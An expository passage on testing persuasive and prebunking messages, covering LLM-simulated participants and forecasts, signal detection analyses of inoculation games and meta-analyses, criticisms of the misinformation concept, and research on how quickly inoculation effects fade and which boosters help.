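The staff also can't judge a simulation by how realistic its answers look. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small language models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The simulated answers were almost as close to people's real answers as the predictions of ordinary regression models. But the language models' errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large as the regression models' errors, at roughly 9 percentage points compared with just over 4. Showing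 the language models answers from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but the estimated effects less accurate in eight cases out of nine. Realism was also an unreliable guide in two other experiments, one of which tested six inoculation messages against climate disinformation.

Li and Ji also found that simulated people were too consistent. Belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with taking action among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the prompt. Simulated residents who liked the city's leaflet might therefore appear willing to leave their cars at home when real residents would keep driving.

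*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that adding detail about each person made a model's predictions only slightly more accurate than those of a model without it. Researchers gave the model individual people's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict how the same people would respond in 19 new studies. The average correlation between its predictions and their real answers was 0.20. This is much lower than 0.85, partly because predicting one person's answer is harder than predicting which message will have the larger average effect. A city that used simulations to choose which leaflet to send each household would be relying on the less accurate individual predictions.

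The staff can also skip the role-play and ask a model to forecast the trial's result. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments, though their method had more difficulty with subjects such as social norms and ethical dilemmas. A dispute about who should pay to drive into the centre may well be among the harder cases.

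Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts missed the reported effects by a median of 0.053 standard deviations and an average of 0.098. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122. The forecasts are impressive, but an average error of 0.098 is still large for a city that wants to know whether its leaflet has an effect of 0.15 or none. Vivalt studied economic interventions, not persuasive messages, so the errors for a leaflet could be larger or smaller. Forecasts were more accurate when the plan for the trial was longer, so it may help to give the model both leaflets in full and a detailed description of the participants.

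Even a very good forecast would leave some questions that only residents can answer. A model reads every line of the leaflet, while a resident may stop at the headline, forget the reply before the attack comes, or hear the attack first from an angry neighbour. The size of the benefit can also differ greatly between simulated readers and people. The briefing in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* improved simulated readers' discernment by 1.29 points but people's by only 0.23.

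Hullman and colleagues therefore distinguish using simulations as evidence from using them to decide what to test. The city could simulate ten drafts, discard those that do badly or produce confused simulated answers, and test the best one or two on residents. It should also ask its own staff to predict the results, because Bickley reports that combining human forecasts with the model's was more accurate than either alone. To include simulated answers in the final analysis, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real people to correct the model's errors. This can make the estimate more precise, but the city still has to recruit those people.

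### How campaigns use these methods

Political campaigns already test messages on simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists use a platform called Aaru to create AI agents that resemble a particular area's voters and poll them about candidates and events. Aaru can also predict how voters will respond to a campaign advertisement. Strategists told Axios that it represents local electorates well and is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. The article gives no figures on whether advertisements chosen this way won more votes.

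On the Democratic side, Chambers and Robinson (2026), in *You Can't Debunk What You Never See*, advise campaigns to have people design a template for prebunking messages, let AI adapt it within hours, and review every output. They also recommend testing messages before using them widely, because one video about a manipulation tactic made viewers more suspicious of legitimate content too. PSG Consulting's *Countering Disinformation 2026 Strategies* offers similar guidance to advocacy groups and news organisations. Chambers and Robinson advocate the method, and the trials they cite measured what prebunking does to an audience, not whether a campaign gains anything by asking an AI for its opponents' best case.

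Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that political parties can use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but should not rely on them for a decision as serious as joining an alliance. One of his reasons is that models imitate average behaviour well but outliers poorly, and outliers can change other people's minds. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, points out in the same programme that human focus groups have never represented the public well either, because they include too many white and middle-class people.

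Novelli's rules would let the city use simulated residents to choose between two headlines, a choice it can change the following week. The city would have to ask the people who work nights at the hospital before deciding who should be exempt from the charge, and an ordinary focus group might not include any of those workers.

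## Better judgement or more distrust

The city's trial would measure how much support its reply preserves, and most trials of prebunking measure how much less people believe a false claim. Neither result shows that anyone's judgement has improved. A person who doubts everything would score as well as someone who had learned to tell good evidence from bad, because both would reject the false claim.

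Researchers often don't rule out the possibility that inoculation makes people more distrustful rather than better at judging claims. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, looks at how credible people found misleading content and how likely they said they were to share it. An article that taught parents to distrust every statement about vaccines, including the county health department's advice, would count as a success by those measures.

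### Measuring discernment and suspicion separately

Signal detection theory can distinguish better judgement from more distrust. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who wants to miss fewer planes can either learn to read the screen better or just report every blip.

Suppose people read a set of headlines and say whether each is true. Their hit rate is the share of the true headlines that they believe, and their false-alarm rate is the share of the false headlines that they believe. (Some researchers count a rejected falsehood as the hit instead, which reverses the sign of the bias measure but leaves sensitivity unchanged.) Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give these formulas:

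d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell true from false, an ability misinformation researchers usually call discernment. Response bias, c, measures their general leaning towards one answer, and is positive when they lean towards "false". The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

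The formulas come from a simple model. Each headline gives the reader some impression of truth. These impressions form one bell curve for true headlines and another, centred lower, for false ones, and the reader believes every headline whose impression exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, and c is how far the cut-off lies above the point midway between them. A true headline is on average d′/2 above that midpoint, so z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c. A false headline is on average d′/2 below it, so z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

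Imagine Anna and Ben each judge 50 true and 50 false headlines before and after a lesson about misinformation. They start with the same scores.

| Reader | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Anna, after | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
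| Ben, after | 29 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

Anna and Ben both now believe 10 false headlines instead of 15, so a study that tested only false headlines would find the same improvement in both. Anna has also become better at recognising true headlines. Ben has only raised his cut-off for believing headlines, and he now rejects six true ones that he used to believe.

Ben's change would do more harm outside the test, where most news is true. If 5 of every 100 reports were false, he would misjudge about 30 of the 100 before the lesson and about 41 after it. Anna would misjudge about 20 after the lesson.

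People already tend to err on the side of doubt. Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of these results, but in 203 they erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news.

### A second look at the games

In the online game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes as fake news producers, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. They use tactics such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and trolling. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Van der Linden, Roozenbeek and their colleagues asked people to rate headlines before and after playing, and concluded that the games made people better at spotting misinformation.

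*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five of these papers, two of which had left the true headlines out of their main analysis. Because participants had rated headlines on seven-point scales, the reanalysis used the area under the curve, a measure related to d′. This is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

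In the largest data set, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, the area rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this small gain to the choice of headlines. The two true ones reported that Donald Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players already rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average, and more suspicion would hardly make anyone doubt them. The false headlines, such as one about a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*, were less clear-cut, so more suspicion could easily lower their ratings.

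A later experiment used more obscure true headlines, including one about poor television ratings for the Super Bowl. Among the 96 people who played *Bad News*, the area under the curve did not change significantly (0.73 before, 0.75 after), but they became more suspicious of both true and false headlines. The 102 people who played *Tetris* instead showed no significant change on either measure.

Across all eight sets of results from players of the two games, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in five control groups. The difference was not significant. Suspicion rose by 0.57 standard deviations among players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

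This is good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but weaker evidence that they did not improve discernment. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the difference in discrimination could be between −0.2 and 0.4, so a useful benefit is still possible. Most of the experiments also had only two or three true headlines, too few to measure anyone's hit rate well.

Comparing average changes in belief would not have settled the matter either. Take a trusting reader who believes 95% of true headlines and 60% of false ones. If she only raises her cut-off, she might then believe 87% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones. Her d′ is still about 1.4, so her discernment has not improved, even though her belief in false headlines has fallen by 20 points and her belief in true ones by only 8. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that the original researchers read too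 much into this kind of difference.

### Two meta-analyses with opposite conclusions

Proponents of inoculation answered with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. If this is right, the lessons produce readers like Anna.

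*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports the opposite. This network meta-analysis of 30 experiments and 30,530 participants compares several kinds of intervention through their shared control groups. Inoculation did not improve discrimination but did make people more likely to call things false, as did media literacy lessons. Only paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without adding suspicion.

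There is less evidence about inoculation than one might assume from the total of 30,530. According to the supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main comparison received inoculation. The larger total comes from an extended analysis that also includes measurements at other times and has 2,711 people in the inoculation group.

In the main comparison, inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.127 to 0.144. It raised c by 0.104, with a range from 0.008 to 0.212. A reader who starts where Anna and Ben did judges about 70 headlines in 100 correctly, and even the top of the range for d′ would raise that to only about 72. The estimated rise in c would make the same reader reject about four more of every 100 true headlines, and nearly as many more of the false ones. If these estimates are roughly right, inoculation neither improves nor worsens judgement much.

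Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of experiments. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the favourable meta-analysis came from its authors' extended research group. If the group's false headlines had unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Stafford had no evidence of this flaw. He praised the preregistration and open data, and the results moved him back towards thinking inoculation works.

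The games that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed came from the same group, however, so the disagreement isn't simply between two laboratories' data. Simchon and colleagues analysed about four times as many experiments, covering videos as well as games. They also used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effect in each experiment partly from the pattern in the others. That makes it easier to detect a small, consistent improvement that separate analyses of a few experiments would miss.

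Statistical choices in the network meta-analysis may also have made inoculation look less effective. The researchers had to convert ratings to "true" or "false", so they treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded participants with missing answers, who made up 27.68% of the total. This presumably removed many people who were unsure and may have had the most to learn. A sensitivity analysis that used only scales without a midpoint included nobody from the inoculation group, so it can't show whether the exclusions affected the inoculation result.

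An older dispute shows how much such decisions matter. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants, and other researchers cited its results widely. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) checked those studies and concluded that at least 11 should not have been in the analysis of how credible people found misinformation, mostly because they had measured something else. These studies carried more than a third of the weight in that analysis. In the analysis of belief in real information, the disputed studies carried 41% of the weight.

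For games and videos, Simchon and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because 729 inoculated people are too few to overturn a result from 33 experiments. Their conclusion would be more reliable if a separate team repeated the tests with real headlines it chose itself. In 2025, Pfänder and Altay, who were preparing an independent meta-analysis, still considered it unclear whether such interventions improve discrimination or only make people more sceptical.

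None of this applies directly to the health department's article, which answers one claim instead of teaching tactics. The AI-written election articles left readers slightly more confident in the national count than the control group, at least at first, so they did not spread general distrust. But the trials did not ask people to judge a mixture of true and false claims. A department would have to ask parents to do that to find out whether they have become more like Anna or Ben.

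### Recognising manipulation and recognising truth

A lesson can improve discernment on one task and leave it unchanged on another. In a 2024 paper, *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues objected that earlier experiments had used invented posts that were manipulative or neutral, but not clearly true or false. They ran five studies with 7,286 people, using headlines based on real news, both true and false. They wrote the headlines with and without emotionally manipulative language, so that manipulation was no longer tied to falsehood.

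An inoculation helped people recognise emotionally manipulative language, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment improved when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, which draws people's attention to whether a claim is true. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, the opposite of what happened to Ben.

A likely explanation is that people learned to ask "Is this manipulative?" and needed a reminder that "Is this true?" is a different question. Accuracy prompts had no clear effect by themselves in the network meta-analysis either. The health department could easily add such a reminder to its article, but Pennycook and colleagues' result concerns a lesson in tactics, and the reminder may not help when it is paired with an answer to a single rumour.

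Daniel Loughnan of Radboud University and his colleagues have also asked whether the games and videos are inoculation at all. Their systematic review, *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (2026), notes that the field applies several recent extensions of inoculation theory in new ways. *Assessing the Evidence for Digital Interventions to Inoculate against Misinformation* (2025), Media Education Lab's announcement of a talk on the review, calls the games and videos promising but says some research leaves it unclear whether they work as inoculation.

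The doubt is reasonable because McGuire measured whether a belief survives an attack, and a better discernment score does not show that it will.

### Protecting a belief from true arguments

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer for each headline. Outside the laboratory, the writer of an inoculation message chooses which belief to protect, and that belief may turn out to be wrong, as happened when McGuire chose to defend yearly chest X-rays. A reader who senses a threat and has a reply ready can use that reply against sound criticism as easily as against a rumour.

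In 1995, the communication researchers Michael Burgoon, Michael Pfau and Thomas Birk published a study of corporate advocacy advertising, in which a company argues for its position on a public issue instead of selling a product. They found that advertisements by the oil company Mobil helped protect people's attitudes against a later attack. That protection is what a company wants from such a campaign, but its value to the public depends on whether the critics were right, which the experiment was not designed to judge.

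The city with the congestion charge could do the same thing without lying. Its staff know that some hospital cleaners finish work after the last bus. They could warn residents that opponents will use "emotional stories about individual workers" to distract them from the benefits, and then explain that most people who drive into the centre have other ways to travel. When residents later read about the cleaner, they would have a reason to dismiss her story as the emotional kind they were warned about, even though it was true.

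A lesson on emotional manipulation could have a similar effect if people took emotional language as a sign that a claim is false. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT likewise helped people keep mistaken economic beliefs.

The usual measures can hide such selective resistance. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes earlier research in which people's response bias depended on whether a statement agreed with what they already believed. A one-sided bias against statements favouring COVID-19 vaccines predicted susceptibility to misinformation better than sensitivity did. If someone became more suspicious of unwelcome claims and less suspicious of welcome ones, the two changes could cancel out in a single value of c averaged over all statements.

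An experiment can detect the problem if it includes true statements that count against the protected belief. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an analysis of how people judged true and false statements, both for climate action and for delaying it. An inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delay, by 0.11 standard deviations. It made no meaningful difference to how they judged the other three types, and in particular they did not start rejecting true statements that favoured delay.

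That is encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory, and this inoculation reminded people to think about accuracy. A message that only rehearses replies for one side might do worse.

The health department could use the same design. A few days after parents read its article, it could ask them to rate false rumours, true statements in favour of the vaccine, and true statements that sound worrying, such as "Some children get a fever after the injection." If parents who had read the article were less likely to believe the fever statement than parents who hadn't, the department would have protected confidence in the vaccine by making parents less informed. It should then rewrite the article, even if fewer parents believed the rumour.

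### Inoculation against inoculation

Anyone who expects an inoculation message can try to reach the audience first. John Banas and Gregory Miller tested this in a 2013 paper on resistance to conspiracy theories. They used material from *Loose Change*, a film claiming that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some participants first read an inoculation message that corrected the film's facts or criticised its logic, which made them more resistant to the film.

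Other participants first received a message that prepared them to resist the inoculation itself. Banas and Miller found that this "metainoculation" made the inoculation less effective. Participants had learned to expect an attempt to influence them, and they treated the warning about the film as one.

Opponents of the measles vaccine could easily copy the method. They might warn parents that the county will soon send an article that mentions their worry in one sentence, calls it misinformation and then gives an approved answer. The warning would be fairly accurate, and it would give parents a reason to distrust the article when they recognised its structure.

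Zhou and Shen (2025), in *Persistence of Misinformation*, treat corrections as one kind of message that contradicts what the recipient believes. On that view, metainoculation needs no special explanation, because the department's article is the attack message for a parent who believes the rumour.

The best defence is probably an article that holds up even when described that way. If its one-sentence summary of the worry is fair, parents who check it against the full argument will see that the two match. Opponents will also have less to expose if the article says why the department expects the rumour and where its evidence comes from. Neither precaution is backed by a trial, but both follow from the reasons for stating an objection fairly.

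### Who decides what counts as misinformation

The philosopher Dan Williams raised the broadest objections to the current form of inoculation in a Boston Review essay on van der Linden's book *Foolproof*. Van der Linden describes misinformation as a virus with a recognisable "DNA" made up of six tactics: discrediting opponents, playing on emotions, polarising people, impersonating others, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Williams replies that no claim can be identified as false from its own features. Whether an election was fraudulent depends on what happened to the votes, which nobody can learn from the style of the accusation.

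His counterexamples are effective. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional. Senior members of the Catholic Church really did conspire to hide child abuse. If polarisation means moving people away from the political centre, most progressive movements, including feminism, are polarising. *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit people who spread misinformation, and this does not make it a worse book.

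Williams also sees a dilemma in defining "misinformation". If it includes everything misleading, it is common in respectable newspapers, which select their stories and sometimes take sides. If it means only plain falsehood, it is a small part of what most people read, and teaching them to guard against it may reduce trust in good reporting more than it reduces false beliefs. The calculation for Ben shows that this could happen, but Simchon and colleagues' results suggest that the games and videos produce few readers like him.

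The paternalism objection is that the virus metaphor treats political disagreement as a medical problem, in which experts decide which ideas are infections and everyone else is a patient. People may hold a false belief because they distrust institutions, or because the belief serves their interests or identity. Treating them as victims of exposure misstates why they believe it and excuses institutions from earning their trust.

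Van der Linden and several colleagues answered critics of the field in a 2024 paper led by Stephan Lewandowsky, *Liars know they are lying*. They argue that researchers can often identify deliberate deception without relying on their own political opinions. For instance, internal documents show that tobacco companies knew about the harm they publicly denied, and people sometimes make public claims that they will not repeat under oath. They also argue that methods such as inoculation respect people's rights because they involve no censorship and leave people free to read and believe the misleading claim.

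Proponents can add that lessons in tactics do not tell anyone which claims to accept. Spotting a tactic can also be useful even if it does not prove a claim false. If emotional language is more common in false news than in true news, noticing it gives a reader a reason to check further.

These replies work for clear cases, and they weaken the claim that nobody can identify misinformation. They are less useful in disputes where both sides are sincere. No internal document will settle, for example, whether £8 is a fair price for driving into a city. The argument from statistical cues also depends on how people use those cues, and Pennycook and colleagues found that recognising emotional manipulation did not by itself help people recognise falsehood.

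Williams mainly criticises the idea of general immunity to misinformation. He accepts that warning people about particular claims may help, though he considers the evidence mixed. His complaint about style doesn't apply to an article about one rumour, because the article has to explain what is wrong with the claim. The question of who decides what is true applies more strongly, since the health department is telling parents that a specific statement is false.

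The department answers well if it shows its evidence and admits what is true in the worry, because parents can then check the reasoning and reject it if they disagree. The city can do the same by quoting the by-law to refute the claim about the general budget. But if it also listed "the charge is unfair" as misinformation, it would be using its authority to settle a question that residents should decide.

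## How long the resistance lasts

The health department might publish its article in September, and the rumour might not appear until November. A city that posts a leaflet about its congestion charge has the same problem if opponents wait a month to reply.

Researchers have measured two kinds of lasting effect. Some wait before showing people the attack message, to see whether they can still resist it. Others show it within minutes of the preparation and ask about people's beliefs again a week or more later, to see whether the immediate benefit lasts. The election trials of AI-written prebunking used an immediate attack, so they don't show whether someone who read a prebunking article in September would resist a rumour in November.

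### Forgetting the answer or losing the motive

McGuire's theory suggests that resistance fades when the sense of threat does, because people no longer bother to defend their belief. A rival account is that people forget what the inoculation message said.

The two accounts imply different boosters, which are later messages meant to restore fading resistance. If people have lost their motivation, a booster should renew the threat, and a short warning that the rumour is still around might be enough. If they have forgotten the content, a booster should repeat the answer, and more alarm would add little. If the memory account is right, resistance should also fall fastest in the first few days, as memory usually does, and a quiz should help because recalling a fact makes it easier to remember.

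*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) combines the accounts. In its model, motivation makes people learn the material better, and how long the protection lasts then depends mainly on how much they remember.

### A rise that did not appear

McGuire argued that people need time to find their own reasons for a belief, so inoculation theorists traditionally expected resistance to grow before it faded.

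In their 2010 meta-analysis, Banas and Rains expected resistance to be strongest after a moderate delay and weaker after an immediate attack or a long wait. Instead, their estimates were about equal for immediate attacks and moderate delays, and lower after two weeks. The experiments they compared differed in topic, message and audience, so they could have missed a small early rise.

A 2018 experiment with 230 people tested attacks two, four or six weeks after the inoculation message. Resistance weakened as the delay grew. The experiment also tested boosters, and repeating the inoculation message looked promising. After an attack, people who had received one such booster had an average attitude score of 0.14, compared with −0.17 for people who had received none, but the difference was not significant. People who had received two boosters scored 0.71, compared with −1.57 for people who had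 received none, and that difference was significant.

The differences are about 0.1 standard deviations for one booster and 0.9 for two. But each group had only about 30 people, so the test of a single booster could have missed a useful benefit, and the estimate for two is imprecise. Resistance also lasted through three attacks in a row, with no significant change from one to the next, but that test included only about 30 people, too few to rule out a gradual decline.

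### Five studies of texts, games and videos

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans. In the first, participants read about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming, together with an inoculation message, and later saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming (the correct answer was 97%).

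When people saw the petition immediately, the average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5% among those who were unprepared but rose from 84.7% to 92.1% among those who were inoculated. Other groups saw it about eight or 29 days later. The second experiment tested the *Bad News* game, and the other three tested a video about emotionally manipulative language.

The table gives the effects for the text, the game and the final video experiment as Cohen's *d*, with positive numbers meaning a benefit.

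| Preparation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 (same text again) |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant (shorter game) |
| 30-second video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 (same video), 0.26 (threat), 0.44 (memory) |

The text's effect fell by about half in eight days, with no sign of the early rise that theorists expected. The effect that remained at 29 days was statistically significant, but a second analysis, which weighed the evidence for and against an effect, found only weak support for it. Reading the text again after about a week seemed to help, though the difference between people who read it once and those who read it twice narrowly missed significance.

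The way the researchers measured the text's effect may also help explain why it lasted so long. They asked about the same consensus the text described, so a person could do well by remembering one fact. The game and the video taught tactics that people had to recognise in unfamiliar posts, which is harder. The text is therefore the most similar of the three to the health department's article, which also answers a particular claim.

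The nine-day test does not show whether the game's benefit had disappeared or only shrunk. Only about 120 people in each group took the test, and an experiment of that size would often miss an effect of 0.24.

### Which booster worked

The last video experiment was designed to separate the effects of memory and motivation. About nine days after the first video, one group saw it again. A second group saw a threat booster, which used emotional music and warned about manipulation without explaining how it works. A third saw a memory booster, which explained the tactics again without the music or warnings.

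The memory booster worked best, while the threat booster added almost nothing. At 29 days, viewers of the memory booster were better than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for people who had seen only the first video. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, this gain is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

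Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory matters most. Their experiment supports reminding people of the lesson, but it is weaker evidence against a role for motivation. At 29 days, people who had watched the threat booster video were no more motivated to resist misinformation than people who had no booster. The video may never have increased motivation, or it may have done so only briefly, since the researchers didn't measure motivation until about 20 days after people watched it.

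One result doesn't fit the memory account well either. Seeing the original video again raised memory test scores slightly more than the memory booster did, but it hardly improved people's ability to recognise manipulation. Perhaps people rewatching the video picked up details covered by the memory test without thinking again about how to use the lesson. A booster that explains the same point in a new way may therefore work better than an exact repeat.

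Dropout also limits what these experiments can show. About 48% of participants in the text experiment and 47% in the game experiment did not complete the 29-day stage. In the final video experiment, the figure was 60%, and those who remained were 53 years old on average. Dropout rates differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups, so dropout probably did not create the effects. But people who return for three sessions about manipulation are probably more interested in it than the average parent.

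### When the test is part of the treatment

In the third experiment, some people took the video test immediately and others took it two weeks later, and the effect was no longer significant at two weeks. In the last experiment, everyone took the test immediately and again at 29 days, and the effect lasted even without a booster. Maertens and colleagues suggest that the first test acted as a booster by letting people practise.

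In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) had some people judge social media posts immediately after watching an inoculation video, while others waited 48 hours for their first test. After 48 hours, those who had taken the immediate test outperformed a control group by 0.42 standard deviations. Those taking their first test did no better than the control group, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment with a game gave very similar results, and the benefit of the early test was linked to better memory of the lesson.

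Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, found that the effect of *Bad News* stayed stable for at least three months when people took regular tests. In a second experiment without regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. Both experiments were small, with 151 and 194 people.

Many published estimates probably overstate how long the resistance from public messages lasts, because someone who reads a county website does not take a test afterwards. The estimate for the climate text is an exception, since each participant took only one test after reading it.

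The health department could end its article with a question, followed by the correct reply. The question might be "A friend says the combined vaccine is too much for a baby's immune system. What would you tell them?" Answering it would be a brief form of active inoculation, and parents could draw on the refutation they had just read.

### A tactic recognised a month later

Recent trials followed people for about a month after they watched a video on manipulation. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* reports two randomised studies that PERIL, an extremism research lab, ran in 2026 with more than 6,000 American adults. The first study, with 2,394 people, dealt with Holocaust denial and distortion. Its videos taught viewers to recognise manufactured doubt, the use of misleading questions to undermine settled facts. Participants then looked for the same tactic in a new post unrelated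 to antisemitism.

| Time of test | Watched a video | Did not watch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| About two weeks later | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| About four and a half weeks later | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

The viewers' advantage fell by more than half, but they did not get worse. People who had seen no video improved by 20 points, apparently from practice on repeated tests, although some of the change could come from weaker participants dropping out. The comparison group may have learned from a couple of tests much of what the others had learned from the video, so the shrinking difference in this study does not show that the lesson wore off.

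At the last test, 57% of viewers could not recall the video, but they recognised the tactic better than people who had never seen one. This is consistent with the memory account, since people often remember a lesson after forgetting where they learned it.

Videos with an AI avatar, clearly labelled as AI-generated, taught the tactic as well as videos with a human creator, even though viewers liked and trusted the avatar less. The exception was the AI video of about 20 seconds, whose effect did not last as well as that of the 45-second version. The comparison concerns only who presents the message, so it doesn't show that an AI-written script would work equally well.

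The second study covered three more antisemitic narratives and found immediate gains of 21 to 35 points in recognising the tactics behind them. But one video, about blaming all members of a group for the actions of some, made the antisemitic claim seem slightly more credible. PERIL found the same problem when it retested the video and tried a slightly altered script. Recognition of the tactic had risen from 66% to 87% among that video's viewers, so a high recognition score doesn't rule out a harmful effect on belief.

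### A half-life from the election trial

The 2024 election chatbot trial gives an estimate of how quickly the benefit of AI-written material fades. Linegar and colleagues measured an effect on belief in the assigned rumours of −0.320 points straight after the attack and −0.200 points after the election. The share that remained was:

0.200 / 0.320 = 0.625, or 62.5%

If an effect fades exponentially, it loses the same proportion in every period of equal length. Its half-life, the time it takes to lose half, is then:

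half-life = days elapsed × ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.625) ≈ 1.47 × days elapsed

The first survey ran from 24 October to 4 November and the second from 11 to 15 November, so the gap between any one person's measurements could be anywhere from 7 to 22 days. The half-life is about 10 days if the gap was seven days, and about 21 days if it was fourteen. If a rumour arrives 60 days after an article, about 2% of the effect would remain with a 10-day half-life, and about 14% with a 21-day half-life.

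Sampling error makes the estimate much less certain still. The standard errors were 0.054 for the immediate effect and 0.079 for the later one. Treating the two estimates as independent, the standard error of the remaining share is approximately:

0.625 × √[(0.054 / 0.320)² + (0.079 / 0.200)²] ≈ 0.27

The 95% interval for the share of the effect left after seven days extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 10% to 115%. At the low end, the half-life would be about two days. At the high end, the effect would have grown, so it would have no half-life. The two estimates are probably correlated because mostly the same people answered both surveys. That would narrow the interval somewhat, but it would still be too wide for planning a booster schedule.

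In the first election trial by Linegar and colleagues, by contrast, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.17 points over a week or more, so the half-life would be about four days if the gap was seven days. But a half-life calculated from such a trial depends on both how fast the protection fades and how fast the attack's influence on the control group fades.

Two measurements also cannot show whether the decline is exponential. Maertens and colleagues describe their results as resembling an exponential forgetting curve, but a single half-life fits the climate text's effect poorly. The text lost half its effect in about eight days. At that rate, the effect would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.07 after 29 days, but the experiment found 0.28. The decline seems to have slowed, so a half-life taken from the first week could understate the later protection.

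Persuasion fades as well. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the effect of a chatbot conversation on people's views fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points over five weeks, leaving 57%. Assuming exponential decay again, the half-life is about six weeks. The topics and measures differed, so this does not prove that attacks outlast defences, but a communicator should not assume that a successful attack will wear off before the protection does.

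Preparing people for a claim can work about as well as correcting it afterwards. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues compared warnings about future fraud claims with corrections from credible sources speaking against their own interests. In the United States, both immediately increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud, but the effects of the warnings lasted somewhat longer.

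### What happened on Instagram

Field studies can show whether a message works on people who are scrolling past it. In an earlier YouTube campaign, viewers quizzed within 24 hours recognised manipulation tactics 5 to 10% better than a control group. The Instagram study by van der Linden and colleagues tested people five months after its 19-second video about emotional manipulation. In the treatment group, 66% of respondents identified the tactic in a headline, compared with 44% in the control group. This 22-percentage-point difference was about the same as in the study's first poll.

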